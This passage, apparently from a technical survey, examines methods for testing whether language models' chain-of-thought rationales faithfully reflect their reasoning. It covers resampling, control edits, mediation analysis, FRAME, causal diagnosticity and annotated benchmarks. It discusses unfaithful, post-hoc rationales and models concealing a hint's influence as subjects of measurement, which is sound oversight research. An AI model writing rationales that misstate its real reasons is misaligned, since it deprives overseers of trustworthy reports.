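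### What resampling costs and leaves out

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation is the amount of computation required. Sampling 100 continuations at each step of a 456-step rationale would produce 45,600 continuations, many of them long. The strict version also discards most continuations. In the invented example, its 53% is based on only 15, so the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way.

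Those 15 continuations are not a random selection either. In some of them, the model may have misread the question as asking about TV owners only. It would then have had no reason to take 24% of 30% and would have answered 24%. The misreading would explain both the missing idea and the wrong answer, but the strict measure would count the whole difference as an effect of the missing idea. Reading the 15 continuations is an easy way to check for this. The more resilient the content is, the more unusual the continuations without it are likely to be.

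Resampling also can't always replace inserting a mistake. If a model never writes 3 × 8 = 22 on its own, resampling won't show how it would respond to that error. And someone worried about tampering, or about faulty text from a search tool, needs to know how the model handles text it didn't write.

Even when both methods are possible, they measure different things. Macar and colleagues also resampled rationales in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model decided "no" 99% of the time. Yet resampling showed that the sentence had very little effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision, and the model would have reached it in other words. An experimenter who changed "no" to "yes" in that sentence might still flip the answer, because models often copy a stated conclusion.

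## Controls and effect sizes

Suppose an experimenter edits the rationales for 200 questions, and 12% of the answers change. Some of those answers would have changed without the edits, because models usually generate each token partly at random.

### The rerun baseline

The right baseline is a rerun that matches the edited run in everything except the edit, such as a new continuation from the original sentence. Rerunning the whole question would let more of the text vary and probably overstate the noise.

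Say 8% of the answers change in this baseline, so the edit accounts for only 4 of the 12 points. If nothing links the two sets of runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.030

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −2 to +10 points. The edit may have had no effect at all. It would take about 430 questions before the interval around a 4-point difference excluded zero, and about 880 to have an 80% chance of such a result if the true difference were 4 points.

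Pairing can narrow the interval without extra runs. Each question gets both an edited run and a plain rerun, and the experimenter compares both with the same original answer. Some questions are unstable, and their answers tend to change in both runs. Those questions cancel out, leaving b questions where the answer changed only after the edit and c where it changed only in the rerun. With n questions in total,

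difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

In each row of this table, 24 answers changed after the edit and 16 in the rerun:

| Changed in both | Only after the edit | Only in the rerun | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 14 | 4 points | −1.9 to +9.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 points | −0.8 to +8.8 |
| 14 | 10 | 2 | 4 points | +0.7 to +7.3 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of about two questions, so pairing gains nothing in the first row. In the last row, pairing narrows the interval enough to exclude zero. With counts as small as 10 and 2, an exact McNemar test is safer than the formula. It calculates how often 12 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 4% of the time. Li and colleagues report such tests, along with intervals from redrawing their questions 2,000 times with replacement. Redrawing whole questions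 rather than single runs matters because a hundred reruns of one question provide no evidence about the others.

Turning off random sampling doesn't remove all the noise. Li and colleagues had two Qwen3 models answer again from the same stored rationales, always taking the most probable token. Between 1.3% and 6.5% of the answers changed, perhaps because of rounding in the computation. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

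### Control edits

An edit may change the answer simply by disturbing the text, which a rerun leaves intact. A *control edit* measures the effect of that disturbance by changing the same place by about the same amount while keeping the meaning. In the question about TV owners, the mistake changes 24% to 20%, and a control could change "at least four TVs" to "four or more TVs".

If 12% of answers change after a mistake is inserted, 10% change after the control edit, and 8% is background noise, then disturbing the text accounts for 2 points and the mistake itself for only 2. The background noise is in both the 12% and the 10%, so subtracting one from the other removes it. An effect as small as the mistake's is harder to establish, and without pairing, its interval runs from about −4 to +8 points.

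The control has to meet the same standards as the edit. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) accepted a corrupted step only if its length was within two tokens of the original and the model did not assign the text a much lower probability. They also generated paraphrases as controls, but did not apply these filters to them. A paraphrase that is longer or less probable than the corrupted step could make the effect of rewording look too large and the effect of the mistake too small.

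A model that ignores every edit gets perfect results on control edits, so good results on them are not by themselves evidence of reliance. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) illustrates this with models that reason in internal states instead of text. On 345 problems, accuracy at the last checkpoint was 96.81% after premise edits that preserved the correct answer, which alone would suggest robustness, but 20.87% after edits that changed the answer.

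Strong interventions can also make the control useless. *VERS* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make it express doubt and, as a control, makes a random change of the same size. At low strength, the doubt-inducing change raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the random change did not raise it. At higher strengths, even the random changes suppressed doubt. Text controls could become useless in the same way if the experimenter rewrites half a rationale at once.

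Subtraction also assumes that the model reacts to both kinds of disturbance in the same way. A reasoning model may stop to check a false number but not a paraphrase. The effect of that checking then remains in the estimate, even after the experimenter subtracts a perfectly matched control.

### Probabilities instead of flips

Counting flips discards most of what an edit does to the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a shift from 49% to 51% can flip the answer, while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% may not. They measure the size of a shift by the *total variation distance*

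TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer x before and after the edit. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if all the probability moved to other answers.

Each edit inserts a word into the question. In one e-SNLI item, three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" to describe the horses lowered Llama 2 70B's probability for "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised its probability for "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. This flipped the label and shifted the probabilities by a distance of 0.70. In another item, children nap on a floor, and the hypothesis is that they are playing childish games. Adding "gloriously" before "playing" shifted the probabilities by 0.21 without flipping the label, so a test that counts only label flips would record no effect.

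Siegel and colleagues use these distances to check whether explanations mention the inserted words that affected the prediction. An older test used only insertions that flipped the label and counted how often the explanation left out the inserted word. On that test, Llama 2 70B did better on ECQA (24.1% left out) than on e-SNLI (29.3%) when it gave the label before the explanation. The new measure, which correlates a word's effect with its appearance in the explanation, reverses that order, with 0.083 on ECQA and 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. The new measure uses probabilities instead of label flips, but it also counts mentions of words that didn't matter, so the reversal isn't evidence for using probabilities as such.

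Probabilities are also a better measure than answer flips when the rationale is edited. If inserting a mistake lowers the probability of (D) from 95% to 55%, the top answer stays the same, but the rationale has influenced the prediction. Counting flips can even give an effect the wrong sign. Suppose a model answers (D) 60% of the time and (C) 40% of the time, and an edit makes it always answer (D). Two unedited runs disagree 48% of the time, while an edited and an unedited run disagree only 40% of the time. Subtracting the baseline gives an effect of −8 points, even though the distance between the edited and unedited answer distributions is 0.40.

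An experimenter can read these probabilities directly only if the model answers immediately after the edited text. If the model continues its rationale first, it will usually state an answer there, and the probability of that answer will then be close to 100%, whatever it was at the edit. In that case, the experimenter has to resample the continuation and count the answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also resamples, because forcing an answer right after a sentence can't show how important the sentence is if the model always writes something necessary later.

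Distances between samples need a baseline too. If a model answers (C) and (D) equally often, two sets of 100 continuations will differ by about 0.06 on average, and two sets of 10 by about 0.18. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this difference, because a distance is never negative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Macar and colleagues use for blackmail, also becomes infinite if an answer appears in the first set but not the second.

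For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can subtract one rate of "yes" from the other, which preserves the direction of the effect and lets noise cancel. In one study of a model's decisions about job candidates, researchers generated 500 rationales for each prompt, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar content. This uses computation better when the aim is to learn what a kind of sentence does, while resampling one rationale many times is better for learning what happened in that rationale. The study used eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, so the effects would probably be smaller on prompts where the model nearly always made the same decision.

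### Direct and indirect effects

An experimenter who alters the question as well as the rationale can compare how much the answer depends on each. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, did this using *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Let X₀ be the original question and R₀ its rationale, and let X₁ be an altered question and R₁ the rationale for that. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model, given question Xᵢ and rationale Rⱼ, gives the correct answer to the original question, and 0 otherwise. Then

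direct effect of the question = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

indirect effect through the rationale = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

The direct effect changes the question and keeps the rationale, and the indirect effect does the reverse.

One of their questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. Its rationale says that one is the Greek god of the sea and the other the Roman god of fire, so the answer is no. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its rationale says that both are gods of the sea. Suppose a model answers "no" at these invented rates:

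| | Vulcan rationale | Neptune rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulcan question** | 90% | 60% |
| **Neptune question** | 70% | 10% |

The direct effect is 90 − 70 = 20 points and the indirect effect is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Changing both lowers the rate by 80 points, however, which is 30 more than the two effects combined. The two sources *interact*:

interaction = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₁₁] = 90 − 60 − 70 + 10 = −30 points

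total effect = direct + indirect − interaction = 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 points

Here either the question or the rationale alone is often enough to keep the answer at "no". If the experimenter starts from the Neptune question instead, changing the rationale moves the rate by 60 points (from 70% to 10%), twice the original estimate. Both estimates are correct, but they measure the rationale's effect with different questions in the prompt. If the bottom right cell were 40%, the interaction would be zero and changing the rationale would move the rate by 30 points with either question.

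In the extreme case, the model says "no" 90% of the time unless both sources change. Changing either source alone then has no effect, so the rationale appears irrelevant even though it can sustain the answer by itself. If the model instead says "no" only when both sources support it, the separate effects of changing each source add up to more than the effect of changing both. It is therefore best to publish the results for all four combinations of changed and unchanged sources.

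Paul and colleagues tested twelve models, all of them now several generations old. Two wrote their own rationales, with these effects in points:

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

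GPT-4 often treated the altered GSM8K rationales as wrong, with good reason, because they were written for a different problem. In those cases it worked out the correct answer anyway, which lowered its indirect effect.

In the main comparison of all twelve models, the rationales came from GPT-4. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 2.6 points with these rationales and 15.3 with its own, so the source of the text matters here too. Paul and colleagues report that models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT, had larger direct than indirect effects, and suggest that this training may discourage faithful reasoning. On GSM8K, however, two of these models had larger indirect effects. ChatGPT's indirect effect was 57.8 points and its direct effect 16.6, while Stable Vicuna's were 45.1 and 2.4.

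Because these effects are differences in accuracy, they can't exceed the accuracy a model starts with. LLaMA-3-70B's indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, but the model probably also solved fewer of the longer problems and so had less accuracy to lose. Gains and losses in accuracy also cancel out. When Li and colleagues removed gpt-oss-20b's rationales on HotpotQA, 19.7% of the answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 4.7 points.

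The same study's conflicts between evidence and rationale provide a more recent two-by-two comparison, with the evidence in the role of the question. Li and colleagues crossed the original and edited evidence with the rationales that the model had written from each. These are the shares of cases in which gpt-oss-20b gave the original answer, with effects calculated here from their figures:

| How the model answers | Nothing altered | Rationale altered | Evidence altered | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
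|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after its reasoning | 96.7% | 31.7% | 77.1% | 65 points | 20 points |
| In a new message | 96.2% | 84.4% | 22.5% | 12 points | 74 points |

The first column is approximate because accuracy with matching evidence and rationale is reported only as an average over both versions. The indirect effect is more than five times as large in the first row, so a published effect size needs a description of how the experimenter asked for the answer.

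Macar and colleagues used mediation to study how a hint affects a model's answer through its rationale. They gave a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 MMLU questions with a remark suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They then copied the first sentences of a rationale written with the hint into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Over 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, which suggests that the hint had biased many small steps in the rationale.

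However, the test used only rationales that ended in the hinted answer. A rationale that reached the same wrong answer by chance would also lead the model to it once enough of the rationale was in the prompt. To measure the hint's contribution, one could copy rationales that reached that answer without a hint and compare the two curves.

### Effects by step position

Ye and colleagues measured how the effect of a mistake in a rationale depends on its position. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 items from each of three tasks: GSM8K, PrOntoQA (deductions with made-up words) and Dyck-n (working out which bracket closes a sequence). In each rationale, they corrupted one step, which might then read "15 × 2 = 32" instead of "15 × 2 = 30". They deleted everything after that step and measured the model's preference for the correct answer.

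Their measure uses the margin LD, which is the logit (score) of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. The effect of the corruption is

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it falls from 4 to −2, so that a wrong answer leads, the score is 150, and if it rises from 4 to 5, the score is −25. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out. Dividing by the clean margin makes averages fragile. An item whose margin falls from 0.1 to −0.9 scores 1,000, even though its margin fell by only 1, compared with 3 and 6 in the examples above.

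| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Gemma scored −52.5 on PrOntoQA, which means that it favored the correct answer more strongly once part of the rationale was corrupted or missing. Ye and colleagues call this negative score "anti-faithful" and take it as a sign of post-hoc rationalization. But the score shows that the rationale did influence the answer, since a rationale with no influence would score about zero.

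They define the *reasoning horizon* as the step, other than the first, at which corruption has the largest average effect. They place it at 70–85% of the way through the rationale and report that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their own table of horizons doesn't fit this well:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
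| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. Two of the PrOntoQA horizons are at the last step, so no later steps could be idle. Some step will always have the largest average, and with 100 items and at most five corrupted versions of each, the average for each position is based on few cases.

The design also mixes two interventions. The model has two good steps to work from when the third step is corrupted, but nine when the tenth is. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can mean that the model barely uses the corrupted step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A late peak could also come from copying, because the corrupted step is the last thing the model reads before it answers.

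It would help to add a third condition in which the experimenter cuts the rationale after the same step without corrupting it. Suppose the margin is 4 with the full rationale, 3 when it stops after a correct sixth step, and 1 when it stops after a corrupted sixth step. Then 25 points of the score of 75 come from the missing text and 50 from the mistake.

Ye and colleagues aimed to include only items that the model had answered correctly, though this restriction can't have worked as described on Dyck-n, where they report an accuracy of 0% for Gemma. Restricting the items this way makes the scores easier to interpret, because every item starts with a correct answer that an edit could change, but it leaves out the wrong answers, which people often most want explained. It can also exaggerate the effect of an edit, because the model got some of the answers right by luck. If a model has a 70% chance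 of answering each question correctly, it will get about 30% of the selected ones wrong on a second run without any edit. The baseline therefore has to come from rerunning the selected questions without edits.

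## Checking the tests on rationales known to be faithful or unfaithful

A rerun baseline and a control edit can show that editing a rationale caused the answer to change, but not that a rationale with a larger effect is more faithful. Checking that requires rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and for an ordinary answer nobody knows the model's true reason. A model that writes "24% of 30% is 7.2%" may have multiplied, or it may have recalled the answer from seeing the question in training (D).

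Researchers therefore construct cases in which they control the reason for the model's prediction, or ask people to judge rationales by hand. Commonly used tests have done poorly on both kinds of check, but the checks also have problems.

### FRAME and the label as its own rationale

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined metrics like the rationale quality score from the noise test, which measure how much a rationale helps a helper model predict the label. They avoided the question of the true reason by using the predicted label itself as a reference rationale. If T5 answers "have fun", the reference rationale is "have fun", and no other text can be more consistent with the label. They then set three requirements:

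1. The reference rationale should get a higher score than any other rationale.
2. The score should barely change when the experimenter rewords the reference without changing its meaning, and should change a lot when the meaning changes.
3. The reference should score about the same however accurate the model is, and whether the particular answer is right or wrong.

They tried four metrics, which differ in the helpers they use. The results for CoS-E v1.0, in points, were:

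| Helpers | Score of the reference | Change after rewording | Change after altering the meaning | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self-rationalizing T5 itself | −34.4 | 5.6 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| Two pretrained T5s, trained on gold labels | 17.9 | 0.7 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Two pretrained T5s, trained on predicted labels | 18.6 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 23.2 |
| Two T5s without pretraining, trained on predicted labels | 23.8 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 5.4 |

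The first metric was bound to do badly because T5 already predicts its own label from the question every time. No rationale can improve that accuracy, and an unfamiliar input can only reduce it.

The second is the rationale quality score of Wiegreffe and colleagues. It changed most in response to a change of meaning, but it failed the third requirement. A label matches itself equally well whether it is right or wrong, so the two groups should score the same, but their scores differed by almost 28 points. The score's dependence on accuracy also affected the noise test.

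The metric without pretraining is Chan and colleagues' own proposal. It ranked highest on the first and third requirements in all three datasets they tested, and did reasonably well on the second. Their explanation is that a pretrained helper's existing knowledge gets mixed up with what the rationale contributes.

Part of the improvement, though, comes from comparing against a less accurate helper. On e-SNLI, the reference scored 9.1 points with pretrained helpers trained on predicted labels and 54.8 without pretraining. If a helper that sees the label is nearly always right, the question-only helper must have been right about 91% of the time with pretraining and only about 45% without it, which would explain much of the higher score. Chan and colleagues concede that such an inaccurate helper is also a poor stand-in for the model whose reasoning it is supposed to resemble.

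A human version of the test used a cipher because people, unlike models, can't be tested without their prior knowledge of language. Five annotators predicted labels for 50 CoS-E questions in plain English and again with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The reference rationale scored 51.6 points in plain English and 71.6 in the cipher.

"Have fun" is a perfect rationale by FRAME's standard, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that option. A metric could meet all three requirements without detecting any unfaithful rationales. Chan and colleagues make a similar point and advise researchers to move beyond consistency with the label.

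### Planting a known reason

A 2025 framework, *causal diagnosticity*, addresses the underlying issue more directly by giving a model a reason that the experimenter has chosen. Suppose the question is whether Rihanna comes from Barbados, and the correct answer is yes.

1. The experimenter makes two copies of a model. One learns that Rihanna comes from Norway and the other that she comes from Peru. Both should now answer "no", for different reasons.
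2. The experimenter writes a rationale for each reason: "No, because Rihanna comes from Norway" and "No, because Rihanna comes from Peru".
3. For the Norway copy, the first rationale is faithful and the second is unfaithful. For the Peru copy it is the other way round.
4. The experimenter applies a faithfulness metric to both rationales with the same copy, and checks whether the faithful one gets the higher score.

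*Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does. With F for the metric and n pairs,

diagnosticity = (1/n) Σ 1[F(faithful rationale) > F(unfaithful rationale)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A metric that scored rationales at random on a continuous scale would get 0.5.

Using two rationales that support the same answer in nearly the same words is a strength of the design, because a metric can't succeed by detecting whether the answer is right or the text is fluent.

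In the main experiments, the copies differ only in their prompts. A line at the top contains the new fact and an instruction to use it, and stays in place throughout the test. The developers used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies about capitals, counting objects of a given kind, and answering questions that combine several facts.

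They also turned the four rationale-first tests into continuous scores. The score is the absolute change in the probability of the original answer for truncation, filler and inserted mistakes, and one minus that change for a paraphrase. Their versions are cruder than those of Lanham and colleagues. Truncation cuts off a third of the rationale, filler replaces every character with "...", and a small model inserts a mistake by swapping one word for its opposite.

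The table shows diagnosticity in fact-checking, with three variations on the Qwen experiment:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Qwen, edited weights | Qwen, rationales written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | not tested | 0.484 | 0.504 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.299 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.243 | 0.468 | 0.478 |
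| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | not tested | 0.493 | 0.510 |

The filler test picked out the faithful rationale in 82% of pairs with Qwen and 28% with Gemma. On this task, the training stage may matter more than the model family, because instruction-tuned Qwen scored 30%, almost the same as Gemma, which is also instruction-tuned.

The paraphrase test had the most consistent results. Its eight scores (two models, four tasks) were all above 0.5, five of them significantly. The highest was only 0.609, so even at its best the test was wrong about four times in ten. No test did significantly better than chance on the questions that combine several facts.

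These figures come from a version of the study that calls paraphrase the most reliable test, but the abstract of the published conference version says that filler tokens performed best overall. In the eight results behind the first two columns and their counterparts on the other tasks, filler averages 0.49 and paraphrase 0.55, so the results presumably changed between versions. Anyone who cites the ranking should check which version it comes from.

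### Scores below one half

The filler test's score of 0.280 with Gemma is much worse than guessing. If the test were merely insensitive, it would score about 0.5, so it must be responding to a real difference between the two rationales, but in the wrong direction.

One possible reason is that the model's prompt already contains the faithful reason. Suppose the Norway copy answers "no" with 90% probability when the rationale is filler. The Norway rationale repeats the reason in the prompt and raises this to 95%. The Peru rationale contradicts the prompt and lowers it to 75%. Replacing the rationale with filler then changes the probability by 5 points in the faithful case and 15 in the unfaithful one, so the test scores the unfaithful rationale higher.

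Paraphrase rewards stability, so the same situation would help it. Rewording a rationale that agrees with the prompt should hardly affect the answer, while rewording one that conflicts with it might. That would explain why the two tests sometimes mirror each other. In counting, paraphrase scored 0.741, 0.847 and 0.936 with instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, while filler scored 0.330, 0.195 and 0.084. The success of one test and the failure of the other could be the same fact seen twice: the answer is steadier with the faithful rationale, whatever the experimenter does to it. (The pattern isn't universal. With base Qwen in fact-checking, filler and paraphrase both scored above 0.5.)

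If this is right, the low scores are weaker evidence against using filler and truncation to measure reliance. A model that has the fact in its prompt doesn't need a rationale to repeat it, and a test of reliance should reflect that. The low scores do show that a larger effect on the answer doesn't necessarily mean greater faithfulness.

### Why yes-or-no metrics score near zero

Some metrics scored far lower still. In label-first tests with Qwen on fact-checking, the helper-model metric scored 0.013, and a test that inserts a word into the question scored 0.000. The original yes-or-no version of the filler test, which records only whether the answer changed, scored 0.008.

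These metrics aren't worse than guessing. The formula requires the faithful rationale to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure, and a metric with only two possible verdicts ties most of the time. If a coin toss decided each verdict, the two rationales would tie in half the pairs and the faithful one would score higher in a quarter, so chance for such a metric is 0.25, not 0.5. If the metric calls a share p of rationales faithful at random, chance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when nearly all verdicts are the same.

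Suppose a yes-or-no metric gets 5 pairs right and 2 wrong, and ties on the other 93. Its published diagnosticity would be 0.05. With half a point for each tie, it would be 0.515, and among the pairs where it doesn't tie, the metric is right 71% of the time. Together, these numbers show that the metric usually ties but is fairly often right when it doesn't, whereas the first number alone makes it look broken.

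The same problem affects the comparison between yes-or-no and continuous versions. The developers found that continuous versions always scored higher, and take this as support for measuring probabilities. But breaking every tie at random would raise a score from near zero to near 0.5 without adding any information. On the questions that combine several facts, early answering rose from 0.060 to 0.490, which is just chance level. Random tie-breaking can't explain a score above 0.5, so it can't account for the rise from 0.008 to 0.824 for filler in fact-checking. The yes-or-no paraphrase test scored 0.278 in fact-checking, which, though below 0.5, is slightly more than a coin-toss metric would be expected to score.

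### Whether the planted reason is the real one

The method depends on the edited copy using its new fact. The developers checked this with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The Norway copy should assign lower perplexity to the Norway rationale than to the Peru one. This held for nearly all pairs in fact-checking but for fewer than half in the analogy task.

The check may be partly responsible for the failure. In fact-checking, both copies learn something false, whereas in the analogy task one copy learns a false capital and the other keeps the true one. A sentence with the true capital is familiar from training, so both copies may assign it a higher probability even if the edit worked.

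Either way, the labels on that task are doubtful, yet the task produced the highest score in the main experiments, 0.939 for CC-SHAP with Gemma. If half the labels were wrong, a metric that always detected the true reason would score only 0.5. So either the edits worked much better than the check suggests, or CC-SHAP was responding to something other than the true reason. With Qwen, CC-SHAP scored 0.318 on the same task.

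Planting a reason is also harder when the answer follows from several facts. One worked example asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. In the example, Caesar had three children and Genghis Khan had sixteen, and the edits change sixteen to seven or eleven. The answer remains "yes" in both copies. But it would also remain "yes" if the model used a memorized sixteen instead of the edited number, or if it used another fact that both copies share, that geneticists have traced the DNA of many living men to Genghis Khan. In those cases neither rationale is faithful, so the pair can't be used to check a faithfulness test.

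Changing the model's weights doesn't settle the question. The developers repeated three tasks with MEMIT, a method that rewrites facts in the weights, and the high scores for the filler and early answering tests in fact-checking fell to chance. Kholmovaia (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reports that such edits suppress the old knowledge rather than overwrite it, and that this is why they fail to carry over to related facts. An edited copy may therefore still hold the original fact and could use it where the edit doesn't apply.

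The rationales are also artificial and come from templates or a language model, so they are off-policy for the model under test. When Qwen wrote its own rationales, the filler test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.475, and the early-answering test's score fell from 0.752 to 0.504. The developers prefer the artificial rationales, partly because the model's own often left out the edited fact. When that happens, it's unclear whether the model's own rationale is the faithful one of the pair.

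They also report that scores with the two kinds of rationale correlate at 0.90 or more on every task. The correlation is that high largely because the two label-first metrics score near zero with both kinds. Among the other six metrics, the correlation (calculated here from the published tables) is 0.84 on analogies, but −0.40 on fact-checking, 0.15 on counting and 0.13 on the questions that combine facts. Six points are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't support the claim that the choice of rationale hardly matters.

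Most of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the few from larger models show no general trend. An experimenter validating a test should therefore plant reasons in the same model they are studying. It is also worth asking each copy of the model for the planted fact first, and leaving out the pairs where the copy gives a different answer.

### Rationales that people have judged

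The other way to get labels is to have people read real rationales. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) collects rationales from four language models, along with experts' judgements of whether each is faithful. For each of the more than 300 unfaithful rationales, the annotators also recorded whether it was post-hoc or contained a spurious chain of reasoning, and which steps were responsible.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checks several automatic measures on 1,303 of these rationales. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and a set of hard biology questions. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen unfaithful rationale as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance is 0.5 and ties count half, so AUROC avoids the problem with yes-or-no metrics.

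The measure closest to the tests in earlier sections removes one step of the rationale at a time and averages the absolute change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful rationale. Another measures how much the answer probabilities shift from each step to the next as the model reads the rationale, which resembles early answering. These are the results for 633 rationales by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

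| Measure | All | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one step | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Shift from step to step | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of steps without support from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

On wrong answers, none of the first four measures did detectably better than chance, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect. This is a serious gap, because 233 of the 340 unfaithful rationales in the full set led to wrong answers. Marking every rationale with a wrong answer as unfaithful gives an AUROC of 0.696 on the same 633 rationales, better than any measure in the table except the judge. The judge saw the question and the rationale but not the correct answer.

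On right answers, counting the unsupported steps does no better than counting all the steps. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, performance fell to chance.

Removing a step gave results in the wrong direction, as filler did with Gemma, because it changed the probability less for faithful rationales than for unfaithful ones. For rationales that people judged faithful, the average change was 0.230 when the answer was right and 0.371 when it was wrong. For unfaithful ones, it was 0.405 when the answer was right and 0.397 when it was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that is only justifying an answer can't.

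Question difficulty could also explain these numbers. Models rely less on their rationales for easy questions, and most of the easy questions are probably in the group with faithful rationales and right answers. That group's low average would then be weak evidence about faithfulness. Under both explanations, the measure reflects how much the model relies on its rationale, and Angdembay and colleagues think that deletion scores may still be useful for measuring that. Zaman and Srivastava likewise recommend metrics based on corrupting the rationale as part of a broader set of tools.

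### How far to trust the annotators

When the step-removal score and the annotators disagree, it isn't obvious which is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies to these labels too. An annotator who reads a correct multiplication of 24% by 30% will probably mark it as faithful, even if the model had memorised the answer (D). The annotations record whether the text looks like the source of the answer, which is related to faithfulness but isn't the ground truth needed to validate the test.

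The annotators may also have seen whether each answer was right. The benchmark's four categories combine faithfulness with correctness, so knowing this could have affected both judgements. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that their main result stays the same when they use a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness. But that label agrees with the categories on 95.7% of rationales, so the result was unlikely to change much.

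The labels have also changed over time. The benchmark's paper reports 185 unfaithful rationales with right answers, while the later release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 107, even though it contains more rationales. The share of unfaithful rationales that led to wrong answers rose from 52% in the paper to 69% in the release. For a while, the documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so researchers who followed it would have swapped the last two columns of the table without noticing.

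Still, the labels on wrong answers don't seem arbitrary. The judge did better than chance on them, and so did a simple classifier that uses Llama's internal activations (about 0.67). The same method gave no significant result for Qwen.

### What instructed rationales can stand in for

Human labels are expensive, so generating unfaithful rationales on demand is an attractive alternative. Angdembay and colleagues did this by giving a model the correct answers to maths problems and asking for convincing step-by-step reasoning that led to them. For comparison, they kept rationales from problems that the same model had solved by itself. Both groups of rationales end in the right answer, and the text they analysed did not include the instruction.

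They then trained classifiers on the activations to tell the groups apart. The classifiers did significantly better than chance in all seven models, with a best AUROC of 0.81. If instructed rationales resemble the ones that people judge unfaithful, the same classifiers should also work on the annotated set.

For comparison, they built a second set of unfaithful rationales with a hint. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked again and added that they thought the answer was X but weren't sure, where X was the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to X without mentioning the hint. The table gives the AUROC on the annotated rationales, averaged over the layers of each model:

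| Classifier trained on | Model | Annotated, right answers | Annotated, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationales | Llama | 0.557 | 0.431 |
| Hinted rationales | Llama | 0.555 | 0.616 |
| Instructed rationales | Qwen | 0.517 | not reported |
| Hinted rationales | Qwen | 0.425 | 0.484 |

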